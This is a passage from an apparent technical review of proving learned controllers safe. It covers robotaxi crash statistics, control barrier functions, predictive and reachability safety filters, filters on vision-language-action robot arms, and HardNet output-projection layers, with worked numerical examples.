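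The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicate and trivial reports, the researchers counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, or about 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern assistance features.

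Robotaxis appear to cause fewer injuries partly because many of them crash while empty, with no occupants to hurt. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of automated vehicles from all US operators with human crashes. Among crashes that met a threshold of severity, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. With empty vehicles excluded, the driverless figure rose to 44%. By this estimate, empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates. Empty vehicles cannot explain the lower number of police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, although that number depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report.

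#### What the driving record replaces

The record shows that statistics can sometimes support the safety of a learned system. They can here because human driving is a much easier target than flight control. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths an hour, roughly 270 times the rate in the first row of the testing table.

The evidence is incomplete even for road deaths. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the 2013 human rate would still need to drive about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human rate at all. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and, at that pace, would reach 580 million in about a year and a half.

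All those miles also have to come from the same system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience. Counting only the miles since a weekly update would leave Waymo with about 4 million. A week without serious-injury crashes would then show only that their rate is below 0.8 per million miles, a limit well above the human benchmark. Counting this way is surely too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but deciding how many old miles still count requires an engineering argument about the software.

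One company's safety record also does not transfer to another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, around 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The public bears the risk while a company builds its record. Waymo calls its statistics retrospective and evaluates readiness through a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

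Premise 3 therefore holds for target failure rates far below those of human drivers, for systems that change often, and for systems not yet in service, but not for a large, stable fleet whose target is human performance.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for the argument for proofs. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that no experiment can show whether formal verification beats other design methods at these extreme levels, so choosing it relies on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. The same limit applies to a proof's assumptions. If a guarantee needs the brakes to deliver at least 9 m/s² in all but one hour in a billion, road tests cannot confirm that they will, so physics, material tests and inspection have to support the assumption.

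### Premise 4: changed conditions and narrow margins

Distribution shift, described earlier for a robot on an unfamiliar table and a driver who brakes late, supports the first half of this premise. Results for the same software can also vary between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. This gap shows that an average from one place is a poor forecast for another, though it can't be attributed to the software alone because human drivers also vary between cities.

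The second half concerns optimisation. If performance keeps improving as the plant approaches a limit, the best permitted operating point is on the limit. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s has to reach a line and stop there in the least possible time. If its maximum braking $b$ is 10 m/s², the fastest plan is to hold its speed until 20 metres before the line and then brake as hard as possible. A cautious driver who brakes at 4 m/s² starts 50 metres before the line. If worn brakes deliver at most 9 m/s², the cautious driver still stops at the line, because 4 m/s² is still available. The optimised car needs 22.2 metres to stop and overshoots by 2.2 metres. The model error is the same in both cases, but the optimised controller has left no margin to absorb it.

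In power grids, too, the cheapest plan loads the cheapest generator until it reaches its maximum output or a line reaches its rating. The optimum is often at a limit, but not always. A controller that holds a room in the middle of its temperature band is optimal and far from both limits.

Changed conditions can undermine proofs as well as networks, which is a serious objection to using such changes as an argument for proofs. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what has changed. A hard guarantee covers every state in its assumed set, however rarely the plant visits it. The braking proof still applies if a learned controller drifts into states that were rare in the recordings, or if a new city has ten times as many sudden stops. But a wet road changes the plant, so the proof fails there, just as the network might. A guarantee therefore protects against changes in how often known situations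 arise, but not against situations outside its assumptions, unless a monitor detects them in time.

Liu and colleagues discovered several previously unknown unsafe scenarios for Autoware. A proof over a complete set of states might have covered some of them in advance, but it could not have covered a scenario that the designers' model had no variables for.

### Premise 5: the cost of a guarantee

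In 2022, El Mabsout described adding safety to reinforcement learning as a research area "in its infancy." In a thesis four years later, Jimenez Rodriguez still describes formal guarantees for learned controllers as an open challenge. The thesis offers some of the better evidence that the challenge is tractable, but it also shows how narrow present guarantees can be. One result certifies that a simplified Segway stays within a chosen set of states even if each physical parameter is wrong by up to 2%, which is less than one adult passenger adds to the mass of an ordinary car.

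The thesis also proves stability results for legged machines and reports that a hopping robot completed over 3,000 hops across stairs, ramps and narrow bridges. But stability is a different property from staying within limits, and even 3,000 hops without a failure would only bound the failure rate at about one in 1,000.

Guaranteeing safety under a wider range of conditions reduces performance. If the car can see 25 metres ahead and must be able to stop within that distance, its top speed is $\sqrt{2ad}$, where $a$ is the worst-case deceleration and $d$ the distance. On a dry road with the slope allowance, $a$ is 9 m/s² and the car may travel at 21.2 m/s. If the guarantee must also cover a wet road, $a$ falls to 6 m/s² and the top speed to 17.3 m/s, and the car has to keep to that limit in dry weather too unless it can reliably detect whether the road is wet. On ice, $b$ is only 1 m/s², so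 the slope allowance cancels the braking completely and no speed above zero is safe. Designers therefore have to exclude some conditions from the guarantee for the car to be able to move at all.

Delay can also cause harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that wrongly judging a better vehicle to be no better than human drivers would needlessly prolong the risks that human drivers pose. If Waymo's estimate is correct, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. A rule keeping those cars off the road until somebody proved the entire driving system safe would have prevented that reduction, probably for many years.

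Advocates of guarantees can reply that nobody has to prove the whole system safe. A safety filter on the brakes needs a model of braking, but not of the camera network or the route planner. This makes the premise believable for individual limits on well-understood machines, although the guarantee still depends on the camera finding the obstacle.

### Harms that the constraint leaves out

Engineers can prove that a system satisfies a constraint only if they can write the constraint in terms of quantities they measure or estimate. They can write "stay at least two metres from the obstacle" this way, but blocking an ambulance or frightening a cyclist into a kerb is much harder to express as a function of the state. A car could do either while satisfying every constraint in its proof.

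The crash records contain a more common example. About half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data are front-to-rear collisions, and this type shows the smallest statistically significant reduction, at 48%. Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles are struck about eight times for each time they strike another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. A proof that the car never runs into anything ahead would not prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. It could conceivably make such crashes more likely if the car met its constraint by braking abruptly, although Jang sees no sign of this in the data.

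A proof can also inspire more confidence than its assumptions deserve, as the voting programs illustrate. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs and receive one input a second, assuming that they fail independently gives a failure probability of about $10^{-8}$ for an hour of operation. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the probability could be as high as about $10^{-2}$, a million times higher. The original calculation follows correctly from its assumption, but an engineer who trusted the result might well have decided that a backup system was unnecessary.

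A good test record can create false confidence just as a proof can, but a proof at least comes with a list of assumptions that someone can inspect. The danger is greatest when the plant's operators never see that list.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and others make the broadest version of the argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), applying it to AI systems generally, whereas the examples so far have been controllers for particular machines. A system counts as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in that world model.

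For the car, the world model would contain the equations of motion and the allowed slopes, the specification would be $d > 0$, and the verifier would be the stopping-distance calculation. The proposal also allows the guarantee to be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the designers are unsure which world model is right, they may use several, or a probability distribution over them.

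Each component poses a problem that is minor for a car but severe for a general-purpose system. The paper requires the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For brakes, a few equations and a bound are enough. For a system that writes software, advises officials or talks to millions of people, the relevant effects depend on human decisions, and nobody has equations with reliable error bounds for human decisions. A sufficiently cautious model would have to allow for almost any human reaction, which might leave the system with no permitted action, like the car on ice.

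The specification is no easier to write. "Cause no serious harm" is not a function of measured quantities, and every precise version omits some cases, as the two-metre rule omits the ambulance. A bound on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the probabilities in the world model, and for rare catastrophes those are too small for testing to confirm.

The paper's partial answer is that a world model need not be complete; it needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require. This works well for narrow tasks. An AI system that schedules generators, for example, needs a model of the grid but not of politics. The main disagreement is about whether a system can be broadly useful while its specification stays narrow enough to model. In 2026, guarantees remain an open research problem even for single robots with well-known mechanics. The proposal is therefore credible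 as a programme for engineered systems but a distant prospect for general-purpose AI.

### Which systems the argument covers

The five premises best apply together to a machine whose required failure rate is far below what any fleet can demonstrate, and whose dangerous states engineers can describe with a few measured quantities. Engineers must also understand the mechanics well enough to bound the disturbances. It also helps greatly if the machine can always reach a safe condition, such as standing still.

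Automatic braking, vehicle spacing, and the pressure and temperature limits of industrial plants fit this description. Flight control mostly fits it and has the strictest failure targets, but an aircraft cannot simply stop, so its guarantee must also cover a safe landing or a handover to another controller. For plants whose controllers act only every hour or so, extensive simulation may be a reasonable alternative if engineers have good reason to trust the simulator.

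A complete robotaxi needs both guarantees and crash records as evidence of safety. A guarantee can cover its braking and spacing under stated road conditions, but the claim that it is safer than a human driver has to rest on crash records, because much of what goes wrong in traffic involves perception and other people. The first premise does not hold for a learned component that only gives advice or whose mistakes are easy to reverse, so ordinary testing is enough there.

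## Keeping the state within limits: invariant sets and safety filters

A controller has to act well before the plant reaches a safety limit. Suppose the maximum braking $b$ is 8 m/s², so that a car at 20 m/s needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when its distance $d$ to the obstacle is 20 metres, it satisfies $d > 0$, and its brakes can carry out any command from 0 to 8 m/s². But even if it brakes fully from that point on, it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. The collision became unavoidable earlier, because the controller did not brake while the car could still stop. Limiting each command to what the brakes can deliver therefore does not keep the state within its limits.

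*Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes a car whose steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car stays on the road at first, but it may reach a state from which it cannot avoid leaving the road. To prevent this, engineers identify the states from which the plant cannot avoid violating its constraints, and add a safety filter that changes any command that would take the plant into one of them.

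### The control-invariant set

For the car, the quantity

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Under full braking $h$ stays constant, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. A car with $h \ge 0$ can therefore keep it that way until it stands still, whereas a car with $h < 0$ will crash whatever it does. The states with $h \ge 0$ form a control-invariant set, which is a set of states from which some permitted control input always keeps the plant inside the set. It is also the largest such set for this limit. At $h = 0$ the car stops just as it touches the obstacle, so a designer who wants two metres to spare would replace $d$ with $d - 2$.

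The actuators determine how large the set is. Wabersich and colleagues use the example of a simulated pendulum, a 2-kilogram mass on a one-metre rod, that a motor has to keep upright. The safety limit on the angle is 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), but the motor can deliver only 3 newton-metres, which is enough to hold the pendulum still up to about 8.6 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 12 degrees is within the safety limit but will fall past it even with the motor at full power.

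### The barrier condition

Nagumo's theorem, from 1942, gives a test for whether a plant stays in a set. The plant's motion must not point outwards at any point on the boundary. For the car, this means $h$ must not be falling when it reaches zero. A filter that used only this test would do nothing until $h = 0$ and then brake as hard as possible.

A control barrier function spreads the intervention out. The filter requires, at every state and not just on the boundary,

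$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If the condition holds throughout, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero.

The distance changes at rate $-v$ and the speed at rate $-u$, where $u$ is the deceleration. This gives

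$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{b}\,u \ge -\alpha h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

The bound limits acceleration, $-u$, to at most $b(\alpha h/v - 1)$. At 20 m/s and 35 metres, $h$ is 10 metres. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter requires braking of at least $8 \times (1 - 10/20) = 4$ m/s². It therefore raises a learned controller's braking command of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s², but leaves a command of 6 m/s² unchanged.

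As long as $h$ is non-negative, the required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver. This is because $\alpha h/v$ is also non-negative, so the required braking is at most $b$, and full braking always satisfies the condition. (A stationary car satisfies it automatically.) This property makes $h$ a control barrier function. The property fails outside the set. At 20 metres, $h$ is $-5$ and the required braking is 10 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s².

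The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. If the car is coasting at 20 m/s, braking begins 65 metres from the obstacle with $\alpha = 0.5$, 45 metres with $\alpha = 1$, and 29 metres with $\alpha = 5$. A small value gives gentle braking but slows the car earlier than necessary. In this example some permitted command exists for every $\alpha$, but *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a large value can leave none when several constraints conflict with each other or with the actuator limits.

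### Three kinds of filter

Wabersich and colleagues compare three ways to build a filter around a control-invariant set. In each case below, the car travels at 20 m/s, the learned controller outputs a command for zero braking, and the filter issues a command every tenth of a second.

#### The nearest safe command

The barrier condition leads directly to a filter. At each step it measures the state, calculates $h$ and its slope, and then solves

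$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the requested command, $f(x)$ is the plant's motion without any command, and $g(x)$ gives the effect of the command. The solution is the permitted command closest to the requested one. Because the command enters the constraint linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. For the car, the answer is simply the larger of the requested braking and the barrier bound.

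#### The predictive filter

A predictive filter works without a formula for the safe set by using the model to search for a sequence of $N$ commands. The sequence must keep every predicted state within the limits and bring the last one into a terminal set, a small set of states in which the designers already know how to hold the plant. For the car, these could be the states in which it is stopped short of the obstacle. Of the sequences that meet these conditions, the filter chooses one whose first command is closest to the requested command. It applies that first command, keeps the rest as a backup plan, and repeats the search at the next step.

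The guarantee follows by induction. After one step, the rest of the old plan is still valid, and the filter can extend it with one more command that keeps the plant in the terminal set. So if a plan exists at the start and the model is exact, a plan exists at every later step.

At 35 metres, this filter lets the car coast because the plan "coast for a tenth of a second, then brake fully" would stop it with 8 metres to spare. The filter first intervenes at about 27 metres. The plan must be long enough to include the whole stop, which takes 2.5 seconds from 20 m/s. With a 2-second plan, the filter could not guarantee safety above 16 m/s.

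#### The reachability filter

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest safe set in advance. It assigns each state a value,

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \text{margin}\big(x(t)\big),$$

which is the smallest margin to the limits that the plant will ever have if every command from now on is the best possible. States with $V \ge 0$ make up the largest control-invariant set. For the car, the margin is the gap $d$, the best strategy is full braking, and the gap is smallest at the end. This gives $V = d - v^2/(2b)$, the same function as $h$. Most plants have no such formula, so a computer solves a partial differential equation for $V$ on a grid of states.

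The simplest filter of this kind passes every command while $V$ is above a small threshold, then switches to the command that keeps $V$ as high as possible. While the car coasts, $V$ falls by 2 metres every tenth of a second, so the threshold has to be at least 2 metres. This filter therefore also applies full braking at about 27 metres.

| Filter | What designers supply | Computation in operation | Conservatism | First braking |
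|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest safe command | A valid barrier function | A small quadratic program | Depends on the barrier function and $\alpha$ | 45 metres |
| Predictive | A terminal set | A planning problem at every step | Lower with a longer plan | 27 metres |
| Reachability | A grid solution for $V$ | Little, once $V$ is known | Lowest, apart from grid error | 27 metres |

All three also need an accurate model of the plant.

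Wabersich and colleagues tested the filters on their simulated pendulum, with a requested torque that alternated between full power in each direction for six seconds. All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits. The barrier filter changed the torque smoothly, but its safe set was notably smaller than the one from reachability. The reachability filter allowed more movement but switched abruptly between the requested torque and the safe one, an effect called chattering that real motors may not tolerate. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead changed the requested torque least, though it needed several orders of magnitude more computation. When it planned only two steps ahead, it changed the torque most.

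### A robot dog and a rolling ball

*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these filters, separately and in series, on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. In series, a predictive filter plans a safe movement and a faster barrier filter then corrects each command. The experimenters rolled a football towards the robot ten times for each of the three arrangements, first at 1.0 m/s and then at 1.25 m/s.

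At the lower speed, the robot avoided the ball in every trial, but how it did so depended on the filter. With the predictive filter, it tended to sidestep, which was efficient but left a small margin. With the barrier filter, it tended to back straight away from the ball, which was safer but took it further from what its operator had requested. At the higher speed, the robot avoided all ten balls when the filters were combined, but had several collisions when it used either one alone.

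Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the predictive filter's failures to its slower update rate, and the barrier filter's failures partly to its short-sightedness and partly to its model, which ignored the limits on the robot's speed. That omission removes the property that made the car's filter work, because a command can satisfy the barrier condition and still be more than the robot can carry out. The result supports the combined design, but ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

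### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train such models on demonstrations from many tasks, and nobody can predict exactly what one will do in a new scene. Safety filters are well suited to these models because they treat the controller as a black box.

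Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier filter on a Franka robot arm driven by two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The filter located the obstacle with a depth camera, enclosed it and the gripper in ellipsoids, and changed any command that would have made the ellipsoids overlap. Each model received 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

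| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The robot collided in every run without the filter and in none of the 240 filtered runs in the table. But with the filter alone, it rarely finished the task, because each correction moved the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover. This is distribution shift again, caused here by the filter. The remedy was mostly to change the training data. Demonstrations that reached the goal by curved or offset paths helped even when they contained no obstacles.

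The models still needed the filter after training on better demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the π0.5 models with the broader training avoided collisions in the sponge task in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence for using the filter and better demonstrations together, at least on a tabletop with one main obstacle. However, the constraint covers only the gripper, so the filter might not stop the robot's elbow from hitting something.

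*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the filter to the whole arm and any object it holds. In 1,600 simulated episodes per method, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes without the filter and 91.2% with it, but only 76.7% when the filter ignored the held object. The system also ran on a real Franka arm among clutter, with a person and a ball repeatedly entering its workspace, but the paper gives no trial counts, so this test shows only that the method can run on hardware.

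A correct filter with complete information should have prevented all the collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in the simulator's contact physics. The first two violate the proof's assumptions about measurements and about how the arm holds an object.

### Freezing and deadlock

A safety filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a small robot can move in any direction, and a round pillar stands directly between it and its goal. The controller requests 1 m/s straight ahead. If $h$ is the distance to the pillar and $\alpha$ is 1, the filter permits an approach speed of 0.5 m/s at half a metre and 1 cm/s at one centimetre. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one, which is to move straight ahead more slowly,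 because any sideways movement would increase the difference. The robot therefore keeps slowing down as it approaches the pillar and never goes around it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work on such unwanted resting points, and Wilkinson and colleagues saw similar failures in simulation. In some episodes, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In others, the arm was already holding something and needed a long detour, but the model's short-term goal was unsafe.

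If a machine can safely stand still, a deadlock prevents it from finishing its task but does not make it unsafe, and a person can step in. This argument holds for a robot arm on a table, but it is much weaker for a car that stops in a lane of fast traffic and fails for an aircraft.

Planning ahead offers a more general solution, but its success depends on how the filter measures deviation from the requested commands. The basic predictive filter compares only the first command with the requested one, so a detour scores no better than slowing down. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead add up the differences over the whole plan. A brief sidestep can then score better than a long wait, provided the plan is long enough to include the far side of the obstacle. The varied demonstrations in the Franka experiment address the same problem through the learned model, which can continue from wherever the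 filter leaves it because it has learned several routes.

The type of filter also affects how the robot behaves. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares two filters that share the same learned value function, using a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The unfiltered controller always lifted the bag and spilled the sweets. A switching filter barely let the bag move. A smooth barrier filter removed only the unsafe part of each command, and the arm slid the bag along the table.

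### Machines with many joints

The most serious practical objection is that engineers often cannot construct the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues solved the reachability problem for the pendulum in about a minute on a laptop, using a grid of about 20,000 points over its two state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, one angle and one speed per joint, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{28}$ points.

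Barrier functions avoid the grid, but the designer has to find one, and the safety limit itself is usually not suitable. If the designer sets $h = d$ for the car, then $dh/dt = -v$. The braking command does not appear in this expression, so the filter cannot use the condition to determine how hard to brake. Zhao and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the high-order barrier function, which differentiates the condition until the command appears. For the car, this produces a rule of the form $v \le \kappa d$, where the designer chooses the constant $\kappa$. A car at the edge of this rule has to brake at $\kappa v$ to stay within it. At 20 m/s, brakes that deliver 8 m/s² allow $\kappa$ to be at most 0.4, so the car must be at least 50 metres from the obstacle, which is twice its real stopping distance. Wabersich and colleagues regard finding good barrier functions under actuator limits as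 an open research question.

One solution is to apply the filter to a simpler model of the machine. Wilkinson and colleagues filter the seven joint speeds rather than the motor torques, and define the barrier function in ordinary three-dimensional space. Sensors map the occupied space, and solving Poisson's equation then gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm and the held object. One update takes about 8.5 milliseconds with a coarse grid for the whole workspace and a fine one around the task, compared with 262 milliseconds for a fine grid everywhere.

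This works by assuming that part of the problem is already solved, namely that the motors follow the commanded speeds closely. Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose filter plans only the robot dog's position and heading, prove that the full robot stays safe if its tracking error shrinks fast enough. They acknowledge that this is hard to establish when the low-level controller is itself a neural network. In that case, they suggest starting with cautious settings and adjusting them until the robot performs well, which is sensible engineering but replaces part of the proof with testing.

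Other researchers learn the filter from data. In *Deep QP Safety Filter*, Kim and Kim (2026) train networks to estimate the reachability value and its slope without a model. They report substantially fewer failures during training, though some still occurred. In *From Learning to Safety*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all filters need a model to predict the result of a command. They instead learn a function that scores each pair of state and command, so their filter needs no model in operation. They also analyse how far designers must tighten the limits to allow for learning errors. They demonstrate the method only on simulated vehicles.

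Filters that learn directly from images are much less reliable so far. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports collisions in 46% to 72% of scenes on two tasks with the filter active. Such a filter can reduce accidents, but without verification it gives no hard guarantee.

### The cost to the task

The safe command nearest to the requested one may not be the best safe command. Suppose a drone can avoid an obstacle with any combination of braking and swerving that adds up to 2 units. The nearest safe command is 1 unit of each. If braking harms the task nine times as much as swerving, with a loss of $9 \times \text{braking}^2 + \text{swerving}^2$, this command has a loss of 10. Braking by 0.2 and swerving by 1.8 is just as safe and has a loss of only 3.6.

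Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, build this idea into the filter by weighting each direction according to how quickly the expected long-term reward falls. The weighting leaves the set of permitted commands, and therefore the safety guarantee, unchanged. They prove that the filter finds the best safe command when the loss is quadratic, as it is for the drone they test, and they bound the shortfall in other cases. They tested the drone only in simulation, and the method depends on a reward estimate that may be inaccurate.

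Some of a safety filter's interference arises because the controller's future requests are unknown. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues also calculated an ideal filter that was given every future request in advance. It overrode the controller only during the first two seconds and interfered far less in total than any practical filter. The practical filters differed little from one another by comparison.

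A filter can also improve performance, because a collision often ends the task. In simulations by Wilkinson and colleagues, the full-arm filter raised overall task success from 49.1% to 55.5%, but success fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in tasks that varied the target object. In those tasks, the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision still nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 38.2%, which means that many of the lost successes had involved collisions.

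An earlier filter that protected only the gripper had a higher overall success rate, 68.1%, but collided in 27.0% of episodes, compared with 8.8% for the full-arm version. The two filters had almost the same rate of safe success, 54.4% and 52.1%. For a robot that works beside people, the full-arm version is the better choice because it collides about a third as often, even though it leaves more tasks unfinished.

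## Constraints on the network's output: built in or verified after training

A safety filter corrects the commands of a network trained without it, and the corrections can take a robot into states that the training never covered. Engineers can avoid this by guaranteeing that the network's own outputs satisfy the constraint. They can build the constraint into the network as a final layer, so that every output satisfies it during both training and operation, or they can train an ordinary network and then prove that none of its outputs violates the constraint.

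Both methods usually apply to a single output, whereas most safety limits concern the plant's state over time. The barrier condition turns a limit on the state into a limit on each command. Other output constraints come from actuator limits or conservation laws.

### The projection layer

Suppose a network sets the power of two compressors in a cooling plant, and the supply contract allows them 10 kilowatts in total. If the network outputs (7, 5), the total is 12. A projection layer replaces this output with the nearest one that meets the limit. Min, Sonar and Azizan (2024), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, give the formula for one constraint of the form $a(x)^\top y \le b(x)$:

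$$\mathcal{P}(f)(x) = f(x) - \frac{a(x)}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^2}\,\text{ReLU}\big(a(x)^\top f(x) - b(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0, z)$. For the compressors, $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = 10$. The excess is 2 and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is also 2, so the layer subtracts 1 from each setting and returns (6, 4). An output of (4, 5) already meets the limit and passes unchanged. Because $a$ and $b$ may depend on $x$, the limit can change with the plant's state, as a barrier condition does.

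Their method, HardNet, extends this to several constraints. A later revision, Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, writes them as $b^l(x) \le A(x)y \le b^u(x)$, with one row of $A$ per constraint, and uses

$$\mathcal{P}(f) = f + A^{+}\big[\text{ReLU}(b^l - Af) - \text{ReLU}(Af - b^u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

The layer moves the output to the boundary of each constraint that it violates, and leaves $a_i^\top y$ unchanged for each constraint that it satisfies. Suppose the first compressor also has a limit of 5.5 kilowatts. The output (7, 5) violates both limits and becomes (5.5, 4.5). The output (4, 8) violates only the limit on the total and becomes (4, 6), because the first compressor is within its own limit and its setting must stay at 4. The nearest permitted output would be (3, 7), but HardNet uses (4, 6) because this rule needs only a short, fixed computation.

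Min and Azizan prove that if plain networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with a layer like this can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The layer increases the distance to such a function by at most a fixed factor, so a plain network that is close enough stays close after projection. The theorem shows that a close approximation exists, but not that training will find it.

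### Training through the layer

Engineers could also train an ordinary network and add the projection only at deployment. The outputs would satisfy the constraint equally well, but the network would not have been trained to produce outputs that are still good after projection.

Suppose the ideal settings without the limit are (7, 5), and a shortfall in the first compressor does more harm, so the loss is $4(y_1 - 7)^2 + (y_2 - 5)^2$. An ordinary network learns to output (7, 5). Projection changes this to (6, 4), which has a loss of 5. The best permitted settings are (6.6, 3.4), which have a loss of 3.2.

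Training through the layer can find these settings. At (6, 4), the slope of the loss is −8 for the first setting and −2 for the second. Here the layer cancels any change in the total by subtracting the average slope of −5, which leaves −3 and +3. The next training step therefore raises the first output and lowers the second. Training continues until the network outputs something like (7.6, 4.4), which the layer turns into (6.6, 3.4).

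The layer can also block learning. If an output violates as many independent constraints as it has components, the layer returns the same corner point even when the output changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Min and colleagues propose a warm start, in which the network first trains for a while without the layer. This may help by bringing the outputs closer to the permitted set.

The timing of the projection matters more in a control loop than in this example, because each correction also changes the states the network receives next.

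### HardNet's obstacle-avoidance experiment

Min and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive past two elliptical obstacles. A conventional controller that ignored the obstacles supplied a basic command, and a network added a correction. The constraints were one barrier condition per obstacle. The cost mainly reflected the robot's distance from its target over a 50-step run, which lasted one simulated second. Training used 1,000 random starting points, and the table gives averages over five training runs.

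| Network | Cost | Maximum accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 351 | 152 |
| Plain, projection added after training | 1,488 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 412 | 12.9 |
| Trained with penalties, projection added after training | 3,297 | 0 |
| HardNet | 462 | 0 |

HardNet eliminated the violations, and its cost was 12% higher than the penalised network's. Adding the projection to the plain network after training also eliminated them, but at more than three times HardNet's cost. Results also varied widely when the projection was added after training. With the penalised network, the standard deviation of the cost across training runs was 5,623, which is larger than the average.

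A violation in this table does not necessarily mean a collision. In the run that Min and colleagues plot, the penalised network appears to avoid the obstacles but violates the barrier conditions, which are stricter than avoiding collisions.

In the revised paper, Min and Azizan repeated the experiment and added an ordinary barrier filter around the conventional controller. Like HardNet, the filter had no violations, but its cost was 948, compared with 519 for HardNet, and it took about 200 times as long to compute. The filter stays close to a controller that ignores the obstacles, whereas HardNet can learn a better route.

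These results are good evidence for training through the layer, but much weaker evidence that a real robot would be safe. The simulated robot followed the same equations the constraints used, so the experiment did not test model error, disturbances or faulty measurements. The barrier condition also assumes that commands can change continuously, but the simulation updated them only every 0.02 seconds.

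The constraints did not include limits on the robot's acceleration either. These could not simply be added, because HardNet's formula allows no more rows in $A$ than the network has outputs. The network has two outputs, and the constraints for the two obstacles already use both rows.

### More constraints than outputs

HardNet's formula also needs the rows of $A$ to be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Three limits on two compressors always break this rule. If the second compressor gets its own limit of 5.5 kilowatts, the inverse in the formula no longer exists. The usual substitute, the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, turns (7, 5) into about (5.33, 4.83), which totals 10.17 kilowatts and exceeds the limit on total power the layer is supposed to enforce.

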